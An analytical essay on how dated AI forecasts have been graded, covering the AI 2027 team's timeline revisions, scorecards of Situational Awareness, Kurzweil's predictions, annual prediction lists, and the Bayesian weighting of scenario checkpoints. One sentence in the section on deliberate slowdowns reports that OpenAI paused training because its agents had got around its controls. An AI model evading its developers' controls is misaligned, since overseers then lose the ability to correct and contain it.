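By August 2026 the team had become dissatisfied with relying on the time horizon. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore added two methods, based on coding uplift and revenue.

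The uplift method assumes that coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, grows exponentially once 1 is subtracted from it. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

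Kokotajlo's date is sensitive to the doubling time. The results of Anthropic's staff surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects, thought growth was slower. Using 3.5 months would move his date to about November 2027.

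The team extrapolated the relation between capability and the leading company's annualised revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forecaster then guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. This method is weaker because revenue depends on things other than capability, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

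Each author weighted the three methods himself, and the team gave most weight to uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods gave him "basically the same answer, independently", and became more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three people would be. The team acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before settling on his own.

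The August update moved the dates only slightly, and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates remained about as far apart as before. When a reader pointed this out, Lifland agreed that it was "somewhat concerning". They work from the same model and much the same evidence, so the gap comes largely from judgements that can't be settled using the model.

### November 2026

Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues revised the August forecast because of METR's investigation of Anthropic. They concluded from the investigation that AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times, and they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress down. Lifland's previous median for that milestone was about 2030.

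They used several methods to turn the speedup into a date. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. They also kept only their model's simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, which moved the median date earlier, to February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 by November is slower than in a typical simulation that reaches 1.7.

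The team wrote that they had no strong explanation for why their model was wrong. METR's estimate was very uncertain, so the model may have been less wrong than it looks. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement because of Anthropic's redactions. That judgement is a fragile basis for moving a median by several years, though the team also had other evidence.

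Some critics thought the team had reacted too late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi complained that forecasters should have made a large part of this update months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were describing the acceleration themselves. He had pointed out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He still thought some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%.

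Naam thinks the new dates are badly wrong. Between June and October, the length of real work tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend would suggest. If he is right that company data matter more than benchmarks, the authors moved their dates in the wrong direction.

### Why the series is hard to grade

The authors have changed the milestone they emphasise. In April 2025 it was the superhuman coder, from December 2025 the automated coder, and in November 2026 the superhuman AI researcher. The automated coder is somewhat weaker than the superhuman coder, so it should arrive earlier. Comparing a 2028 forecast for the automated coder with the scenario's March 2027 date for the superhuman coder therefore understates how far the forecast had moved. The AGI medians are better for comparing dates, because the project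 applies the TED-AI definition to the whole series, even if it fits some of the early forecasts poorly.

Since August 2026, the forecasts have also been conditional on AI development going "as fast as is technically feasible", without, for example, government intervention to slow it down. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this. The project's supplementary material implied that they allowed for such slowdowns, but the authors admit that they hadn't thought much about it and that some of them had assumed there would be none. If an author had been allowing for slowdowns, the new condition should move their date earlier even without new evidence about AI.

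The condition makes sense for a group that wants to change the outcome. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments took that advice, an unconditional forecast of AGI in 2028 would fail because the group had persuaded them. But with the condition, a grader will have to judge how quickly AI would have developed without the delay, which nobody can observe.

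By late 2026, deliberate slowdowns had already begun. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and told the Associated Press that it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

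On a strict reading, the condition has already failed, because both companies could have gone faster. That reading would make the forecasts impossible to grade, which the authors can't have intended, and in November they wrote of a "substantial" slowdown instead. The known pauses lasted weeks, while the forecasts are uncertain by years. METR also found that in October, after Anthropic's pause, the company was still improving its models about twice as fast as before. So the August pauses are too small to excuse a large miss. If AGI arrives two years after a forecast's median date, a grader could subtract a few weeks and count the rest as error. OpenAI's September pause had no fixed end and could matter more if it lasted.

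It is also unclear what counts as a deliberate delay. OpenAI stopped training because its agents had got around its controls. If a company can't train a more capable model without losing control of it, it has arguably reached a technical limit, and the delay should count against the forecast. But OpenAI could have accepted the danger and continued, which would make the delay deliberate. A forecaster should decide which interpretation to use before the date arrives.

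### Honest updates or moved goalposts?

The authors' revisions look like honest updating rather than moving the goalposts, which means changing what counts as success after seeing the result. They changed their milestones and conditions before any of their medians came due, so they were not excusing a miss. They adopted the "technically feasible" condition on 16 August, two days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause. They have also moved their dates both earlier and later, published most of their reasons, and reported that their own model had given the November evidence a chance of less than 4%.

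The original forecasts should still be graded, even after the revisions. Somebody who moves the date every few months will eventually have a recent forecast close to the truth, so it would be unfair to judge only the last one. The April 2025 medians were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Missing them wouldn't discredit either man. Zvi's *AI #194* points out that for a well-calibrated forecaster, half of all events happen after the median. He compares the appropriate loss of credibility to what the election forecaster Nate Silver would have deserved if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance, while others had called Clinton's victory 99% certain.

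Later forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate. If AGI arrives in 2028, Kokotajlo's median from April 2025 will have been right, and the median he gave nine months later, with more evidence and a more careful model, will have been more than two years too late.

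## How have other dated AI predictions been graded?

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* came out ten months before *AI 2027* and also treats 2027 as a plausible year for AGI. It gives figures for many of the steps toward AGI, and several people have compared those figures with what happened. Volunteers have graded the inventor Ray Kurzweil's much older predictions for 2009 and 2019. Other forecasters publish yearly lists or probabilities without a story connecting them.

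### Three gradings of Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He expected the computing power used to train leading models to grow by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) each year, and better algorithms to contribute another half. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) that these gains multiply, so together they would give tenfold growth a year.

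Nathan Delisle checked the figures in Aschenbrenner's essay in June 2025, a year after it came out, and concluded that public data broadly supported them. His evidence is strongest on spending. Aschenbrenner's trend implied about $300 billion of AI investment for 2025, and four American technology companies alone had planned to spend about $320 billion, though not all of it was for AI. Delisle also reported shortfalls. The largest training clusters he could find had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, while the trend implied 300,000.

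Delisle's case is weaker on algorithms, which he estimated were improving by between 0.2 and 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. That is a range of 1.6-fold to 6.3-fold, so a prediction of 3.2-fold could hardly have failed. Some of his verdicts are also more generous than his numbers justify. The essay implied that AI chips would take up around 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Delisle calculated 6–7% and still counted the prediction as met. He got close to the predicted 3% of American electricity demand only by including power that companies had contracted for but weren't yet using.

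In March 2026, Jamie Harris published a broader evaluation, for which AI did most of the analysis. Claude compared the essay's main claims with the evidence, and Gemini criticised the results in two rounds. Harris wrote the prompts and worked on the presentation. The first version included little about the race between the United States and China, which a reader considered the essay's central claim. Harris then added a section on it.

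*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) followed in June and gives verdicts on eight claims:

- **On track:** models outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026; computing power and algorithms improve at the predicted rate; spending heads towards a trillion dollars
- **Wrong:** open-source models fade, leaving American companies with a lasting lead
- **Open:** AGI by 2027; a formal US government AI project by 2027 or 2028
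- **Too early to grade:** an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029; superintelligence and a decisive advantage for whoever has it in the 2030s

The second "on track" verdict relies on Delisle's audit, which was a year old by then, so the verdict adds no new evidence. Open-source models did not fade as predicted. Chinese models that anyone can download were three to six months behind the best American ones. A defender could answer that the very best models were still proprietary, as Aschenbrenner had said they would be. The scorecard grades the broader reading of the prediction because the essay's policy advice, such as treating trained models as state secrets, depends on it. That choice seems right. The scorecard would reopen the question if the gap exceeded 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

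### The $100 billion claim

The prediction about AI revenue shows how much a grade can depend on wording. Aschenbrenner estimated that a big technology company, such as Google or Microsoft, would reach $100 billion in annualised revenue from AI in mid-2026. OpenAI's revenue had been doubling about every six months. He assumed that a company would reach $10 billion in early 2025 and extended the trend from there, a method he admitted was very naive.

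The date is slightly early even on those assumptions. Going from $10 billion to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months. Twenty months after January 2025 is September 2026.

Delisle found that Microsoft had passed the $10 billion mark on time, with $13 billion in January 2025. He considered the next step, $20–40 billion by the end of that year, unproven and thought revenue was growing more slowly than Aschenbrenner had predicted. OpenAI reached about $20 billion, the bottom of that range, by December. Harris called revenue Aschenbrenner's "clearest miss" because the best figure in March 2026 was $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad for March, and Harris agreed that the rating was harsh and softened the wording.

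The June scorecard discusses revenue but leaves it out of the list of eight verdicts. Counting it as a miss would have made the tally three on track and two wrong. The scorecard also used old figures, putting Anthropic's annualised revenue at $19–20 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that this revenue started the year at $9 billion and more than tripled in the first quarter.

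By the end of July, Anthropic had reportedly passed $65 billion. You and Bye put OpenAI above $40 billion in late August, up from $13 billion a year earlier, so the two companies together had passed $100 billion by then, a month or two after the deadline. But the prediction was about a single company, and even the leaked figures from late September put OpenAI only near $70 billion. The prediction missed its date, but the error was fairly small when growth is measured in doublings from $10 billion. By that measure, the leading company had covered about 80% of the predicted growth by the end of July.

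### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies predictions about AI, organised volunteers to grade the chapter on 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) explains that he first graded ten random predictions himself, then decided that one person's judgement was too unreliable. He divided the text into 172 predictions and recruited nine volunteers, who marked them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. One volunteer graded all 172. A separate group graded predictions through Youtopia, a website where people earned points for good deeds.

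Kurzweil had already graded himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Of 147 predictions for 2009, he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* quotes another of his counts, in which he rated 89 of 108 predictions from the same book entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. The table compares the results, with some percentages recalculated.

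| Who graded the 2009 predictions | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, count of 108 | 108 | 94% | At most 6% |
| Kurzweil, count of 147 | 147 | 86% | 2% (another 12% partially correct) |
| Armstrong, random sample | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |

Part of the difference comes from how generously the graders read the text. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this true because people carried smartphones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves. He also marked as true his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, because cameras and music players are computers. He accepted some predictions that were still a few years away, arguing that he had made them for decades, not exact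 years. He had a stronger case when he complained about a critic who listed three correct predictions and five false ones and ignored the rest.

Kurzweil described his record the same way after the volunteers' results as he had before. He told Fortune in 2017 that 86% of the predictions had been correct and 78% "exactly to the year". When the interviewer asked for one that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009.

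Another part of the difference comes from how the graders divided the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong treated this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored 50% just for predicting that local roads would not change. In a comment on Armstrong's post, a reader named Carl raised a related problem. One forecaster might predict continued progress in computer chips once, while another predicts it separately for laptops, supercomputers and software. If progress continues, the second forecaster gets a far higher score for the same insight.

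Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019. In his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he offered each person 105 predictions in random order. Thirty-four people returned grades, including Kokotajlo, who wrote *What 2026 looks like* the following year. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers marked 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false, a much worse result than for 2009. They disagreed a fair amount about individual predictions, but all rejected five, including that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that virtual touch would feel fully convincing.

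Some readers thought Kurzweil had the right developments but the wrong dates. If everything arrives ten years late, his predictions for 2019 should mostly come true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long (a pace multiplier of 0.5), they should mostly come true by 2039, because he was looking 20 years ahead. Armstrong suggested grading them again in both years. Those results will need careful interpretation, because outside events can also make predictions come true. One reader pointed out that Kurzweil's predictions that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely went from false to true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

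### Yearly predictions without a story

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Since 2018 the report has graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit earns half a point. Partial credit matters most for the latest batch, which had two hits, five partial hits and three misses, and scores 20% without partial credit and 45% with it.

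The authors grade their own predictions, but they never edit the original wording, and they publish a reason for each verdict. They give half credit for a partial hit, which can be the right event on a smaller scale or the right trend with a different company behind it. Their predictions about industry scored highest, at 75%, while those about investment and geopolitics scored lowest, at 38% each. Those two subjects have only four predictions each, so changing a single miss to a hit would raise a subject's score from 38% to 63%.

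Most of the misses were right about what would happen but wrong about when. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The authors still counted the prediction as a miss because it came true three years after its deadline.

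AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran the AI 2025 forecasting survey. It collected numerical forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers. The table gives the main results from Epoch AI's analysis. An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
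|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

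The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Forecasters underestimated progress in hacking, partly because some expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Forecasters also overestimated public concern about AI, as *AI 2027* did.

The median forecast for revenue was about half the true figure. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of that dated from August 2024, and the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still below the true figure. *AI 2027*, which came out a few months later, did better by predicting $18 billion for the leading company alone.

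The survey's intervals can be used to check calibration, or whether events happen as often as a forecaster's probabilities imply. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome, which is close to the ideal 80%, but for revenue only 58% did. The average also rests on just seven outcomes, however many people took part. If revenue grows unexpectedly fast, nearly everyone's forecast will be too low at once, so another year could give a very different average.

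The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its risk ratings in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for these forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters by. A fourth question, about persuasion, produced no result because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

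### Five easy tasks and five hard ones

Cotra, who came third in the survey, published ten predictions of her own in January 2026. In each of five areas, she chose a task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She graded them on 13 August in the post *Hurtling through 2026* on her blog Planned Obsolescence.

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status | Task with a 20% chance | Status |
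|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
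| Making games | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Maths | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

If Cotra's probabilities are well calibrated, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. Nobody can check that until January. Her impression was that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but she did not calculate this figure.

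Her probabilities add up to five successes for the year, so about three should have arrived by 13 August if successes came at an even rate. She had three, counting the visual novel but not the maths paper. With the paper she had four, about 30% more than expected. AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people told her that agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. She considered the prediction "beaten in spirit" because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics in January.

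Cotra asked two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help with the grading, and they disagreed about the birthday party. Fable's answer was that it had probably happened without anybody documenting it, while Sol's was that it probably hadn't happened. Cotra preferred Sol's answer but left the verdict as unclear, because an agent might manage the job for somebody willing to spend enough money. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she thinks favours AI.

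### Why the hit rates can't be ranked

The form of a prediction limits what a grader can calculate from it:

| Predictions | What a grader can calculate |
|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | A pace for trends with figures, such as revenue; only a verdict for claims such as the fading of open-source models |
| Kurzweil's predictions | A hit rate, which depends on how the grader divides the text; a rough pace if somebody grades them again later |
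| State of AI Report | A hit rate, but no calibration, because the predictions have no probabilities |
| AI 2025 survey | The size of each error, calibration, and a pace for quantities with a known starting value |
| Cotra's ten predictions | Calibration once the year is over, and a very rough pace before then |

On the survey's revenue question, for example, the median forecast implied that revenue would double 1.8 times from $4.7 billion. It actually doubled 2.7 times, which is about 1.5 times the forecast pace. This ratio can't be calculated for a prediction that a company will buy a competitor within a year.

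Several of these records include a hit rate, but the rates are a poor basis for ranking forecasters because they can depend far more on the grader than on the forecaster. Spicer marked 54% of the predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay as correct, the State of AI Report gave itself 48%, and Armstrong's nine volunteers gave Kurzweil 42% for 2009. However, graders have given Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 anything from 30% to 94%.

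The predictions also differ in how far they look ahead and how surprising they are. Kurzweil made his predictions for 2009 ten years ahead, while the State of AI Report looks one year ahead. The State of AI Report points out that predicting that nothing unusual will happen could earn a good score, but that such a record would be worthless. Spicer tries to correct for this with difficulty ratings, which he borrowed from Arb, but they depend on one person's sense in 2025 of what had seemed hard in 2021.

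Ranking forecasters makes sense when they answer the same questions at the same time, as in the AI 2025 survey. Epoch AI used the survey to compare people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with people who expected this later. The group expecting it later did slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.39).

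## What does early accuracy say about a scenario's later claims?

A detailed story about the future is almost certainly false as a whole, as Kokotajlo accepts. Most of its predictions can still come true. Suppose a scenario has ten checkpoints, each with an independent 80% chance of coming true. The chance that all ten come true is 0.8^10, or about 11%. But the expected number is eight, and the chance of at least seven is about 88%.

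Graders mark each checkpoint separately because marking only whole scenarios would usually give a more accurate author and a less accurate one the same mark. Suppose a scenario has ten independent checkpoints. An author with an 80% chance of getting each one right can expect eight hits, but would still miss at least one, and so fail, 89% of the time. An author with a 30% chance on each would fail almost every time, with three hits expected.

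### When checkpoints depend on one another

Real checkpoints often share a cause. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI agents become reliable. If they do, each of the ten checkpoints has a 95% chance of coming true, and if they don't, each has a 20% chance. Every checkpoint then has an 80% chance overall (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the author can expect eight hits, just as if the checkpoints were independent. But the chance of getting all ten is about 48%, compared with 11% for independent checkpoints, and there is a 20% chance that agents don't become reliable and the author can expect only two hits. A grader who sees nine hits has mostly learned that agents became reliable, and shouldn't count them as nine separate successes.

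The expected number of hits is lower if each event can happen only after the one before it. If each of ten events has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, there is still an 11% chance that all ten happen, but the author can expect only about 3.6 hits, because one failure prevents every later event. The 2027 chapters of *AI 2027* are close to this pattern, since the superhuman coder leads to the superhuman AI researcher, which leads to superintelligence.

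Suppose a scenario is a chain of ten events, each with an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has. Early hits then make the ending more likely, even if they are no evidence of the author's skill. Once the first five events have happened, the chance of the tenth rises from 11% to about 33%, assuming the remaining steps are no harder than they looked at the start. In *AI 2027*, the early steps mostly extend existing trends, while the later ones require AI to do research that only humans have done so far, so success with the early steps is weak evidence about the later ones.

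### How much a hit is worth

A correct prediction supports a scenario only to the extent that people with a rival view thought the event less likely. To calculate how much, a reader can use Bayes' rule, multiplying her odds that the scenario's view is right by the event's probability under that view divided by its probability under the rival view.

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a "fast" view of AI is right and an 80% chance that a "slow" view is right.

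| Checkpoint | Probability on the fast view | Probability on the slow view | Her belief in the fast view after a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many programmers pay for AI agents | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| AI makes AI research five times as fast | 60% | 15% | 50% | 11% |

Her odds on the fast view start at 1 to 4, or 20%. The research speedup was four times as likely under the fast view as under the slow view, so if it happens, her odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. Programmers paying for agents was likely under both views, so seeing it happen barely changes her odds. Even ten separate correct predictions with those same probabilities would raise her belief in the fast view only to 30%. If programmers didn't pay for agents, her odds would fall, because that prediction had a higher probability under the fast view.

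The research checkpoint is weaker evidence if nobody can observe it directly. Suppose auditors report a speedup 80% of the time when it has happened, and 30% of the time when it hasn't. Their report would raise her belief from 20% to about 29%, instead of the 50% she would reach by observing the speedup directly.

### The rival view

The best-known alternative to *AI 2027* is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but slowly. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they explain that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, and that deployment depends on products, habits, laws and institutions. An AI can't remove these limits on deployment by improving its own design.

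Better coding agents are therefore only weak evidence for one view over the other. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 was no reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree. Benchmark scores are equally weak evidence. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for companies to train on.

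Revenue is slightly more informative, because customers have to adopt a product before they pay for it. Very fast revenue growth is somewhat more surprising to people who expect slow adoption. But OpenAI's reported revenue of nearly $70 billion a year is less than a tenth of 1% of world output, so most of the economy could still change slowly.

It is hard to be more exact because Narayanan and Kapoor did not forecast revenue and don't write dated scenarios. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what 2027 will look like, they say it will be much like 2025. They think scenario forecasting makes sense only to people who already share the *AI 2027* worldview, and that human choices could still lead to radically different futures. Their position is consistent, but comparing the two views with Bayes' rule requires guessing the probabilities on one side.

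They predict more concretely that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

### What would separate the two sides

In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher at Anthropic, then brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen to write a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November. They all thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

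They wrote in their statement that metrics for telling which future was coming would be an important contribution, and that they were working on some. The statement contains none, but it shows where their expectations differ. "Strong AGI" here means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper.

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
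| How well do benchmarks predict usefulness in real work? | There is a gap, but some tests, such as RE-Bench, are important evidence | Poorly; a superhuman score on a coding test doesn't mean AI can replace programmers |
| What happens when AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, could hold it back |
| When will AI become reliable at simple errands? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
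| Will strong AGI arrive within a decade? | More likely than not | Not soon; if people build and deploy it by then, the normal technology view has failed |

According to a commenter in *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said in an interview that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Kokotajlo calls 2026 the year of the AI assistant, but the two could easily disagree about whether a particular product meets that description.

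The two sides appear to agree on less now than when they wrote the statement. Both then expected strong AGI to arrive no earlier than 2029 and the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project gave a similar milestone, TED-AI, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Unless Narayanan and Kapoor have shortened their forecasts as much, events in 2027 will distinguish the two views much better than those of the previous two years did.

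A strong rise in AI R&D uplift would separate them most clearly. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to Amdahl's law, which describes how the slow parts of a job limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. If AI makes half of the work 100 times as fast, the whole job goes only about twice as fast:

> 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100) = 1.98

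*AI 2027* predicts an uplift of 10 in June 2027 and 50 in September, which would require AI to speed up at least 90% and 98% of the work, respectively. An uplift of 2.4, the rough estimate for Anthropic in late 2026, requires only 58%. That is compatible with either view, because both sides agreed in Asterisk that automating parts of AI research would speed it up, "but not dramatically so". It still counts somewhat in favour of *AI 2027*, because Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself. They also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens.

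Whether uplift can rise that far depends partly on whether AI can handle the less predictable parts of research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, tested this with two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

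The original authors rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed sensible ideas, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half the money. They also had AI reviewers check their drafts. The reviewers found many of the flaws that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

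Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor, who both took part, acknowledge that their known position could have influenced the study, and they recruited collaborators with other views.

Even if the result holds up, it does little to show which side is right. In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder of March 2027 still has poor research taste, so agents that program well but have poor judgment in mid-2026 are consistent with the scenario. If both papers had been accepted, that would have been much stronger evidence for the scenario than their rejection is against it. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. A repeat in late 2027 would be more informative, because by then the scenario has an AI that matches the best human researchers.

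### How much the 2021 record should count

Collier found parts of the second half of *AI 2027* intuitively implausible, but Kokotajlo's earlier essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", had been "pretty right". She asked him how much that success should make her trust him. He answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The events in *AI 2027* were arguably easier to predict because they were fewer years ahead, but the scenario covers more technological transitions. It includes those in the 2021 essay and adds large groups of agents working together, models that keep learning after their release, completely new designs, and an intelligence explosion.

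Kokotajlo had made a similar point to Thane in 2025. He said that *AI 2027* felt more speculative to him than the 2021 essay had when he wrote it, because the newer scenario follows ordinary trends for only about two years before "things go wild". He thought it would be a huge achievement if *AI 2027* looked as accurate in 2029 as the 2021 essay did in 2025.

The 2021 record is therefore strongest as evidence about *AI 2027*'s technical predictions for 2025 and 2026, which most resemble the 2021 predictions that came true. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about technology "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about its social effects were, overall, not even in the right direction. The 2021 essay thus gives readers little reason to trust the many turning points in *AI 2027* that are political, including the theft of Agent-2, the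 leaked memo and the committee's vote.

If Kokotajlo's skill in 2021 was watching the right things early, as Thane suggested, he may have less of an advantage now that many people watch them. Thane found *AI 2027* "very… ordinary". Kokotajlo guessed that two thirds of this was because Thane had learned more about AI since 2021, and one third was because *AI 2027* was more cautious. It dropped many of the stranger ideas, partly because more people had scrutinised it.

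Collier also argued that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Kokotajlo thinks people overuse the phrase. He agrees that unlikely claims need more evidence, but thinks people often misjudge what is unlikely. His example was economists who rule out growth above 10% a year because it has never happened, although rabbits and grass can multiply within weeks. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they wouldn't live through an industrial revolution.

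The disagreement about *AI 2027* is mostly about how likely Kokotajlo's view of AI seemed before considering the 2021 record. Suppose two readers agree that the record is four times as likely if his view is right as if it is wrong. A reader who started at 20% should move to 50%, while one who started at 1% should move to only about 4%.

### The selection problem

The 2021 essay became famous partly because its predictions did well. Suppose 20 people make detailed forecasts and each has a 10% chance of an impressive record through luck alone. The chance that at least one gets such a record by luck is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Readers who hear only about the successful forecaster will overestimate that person's skill.

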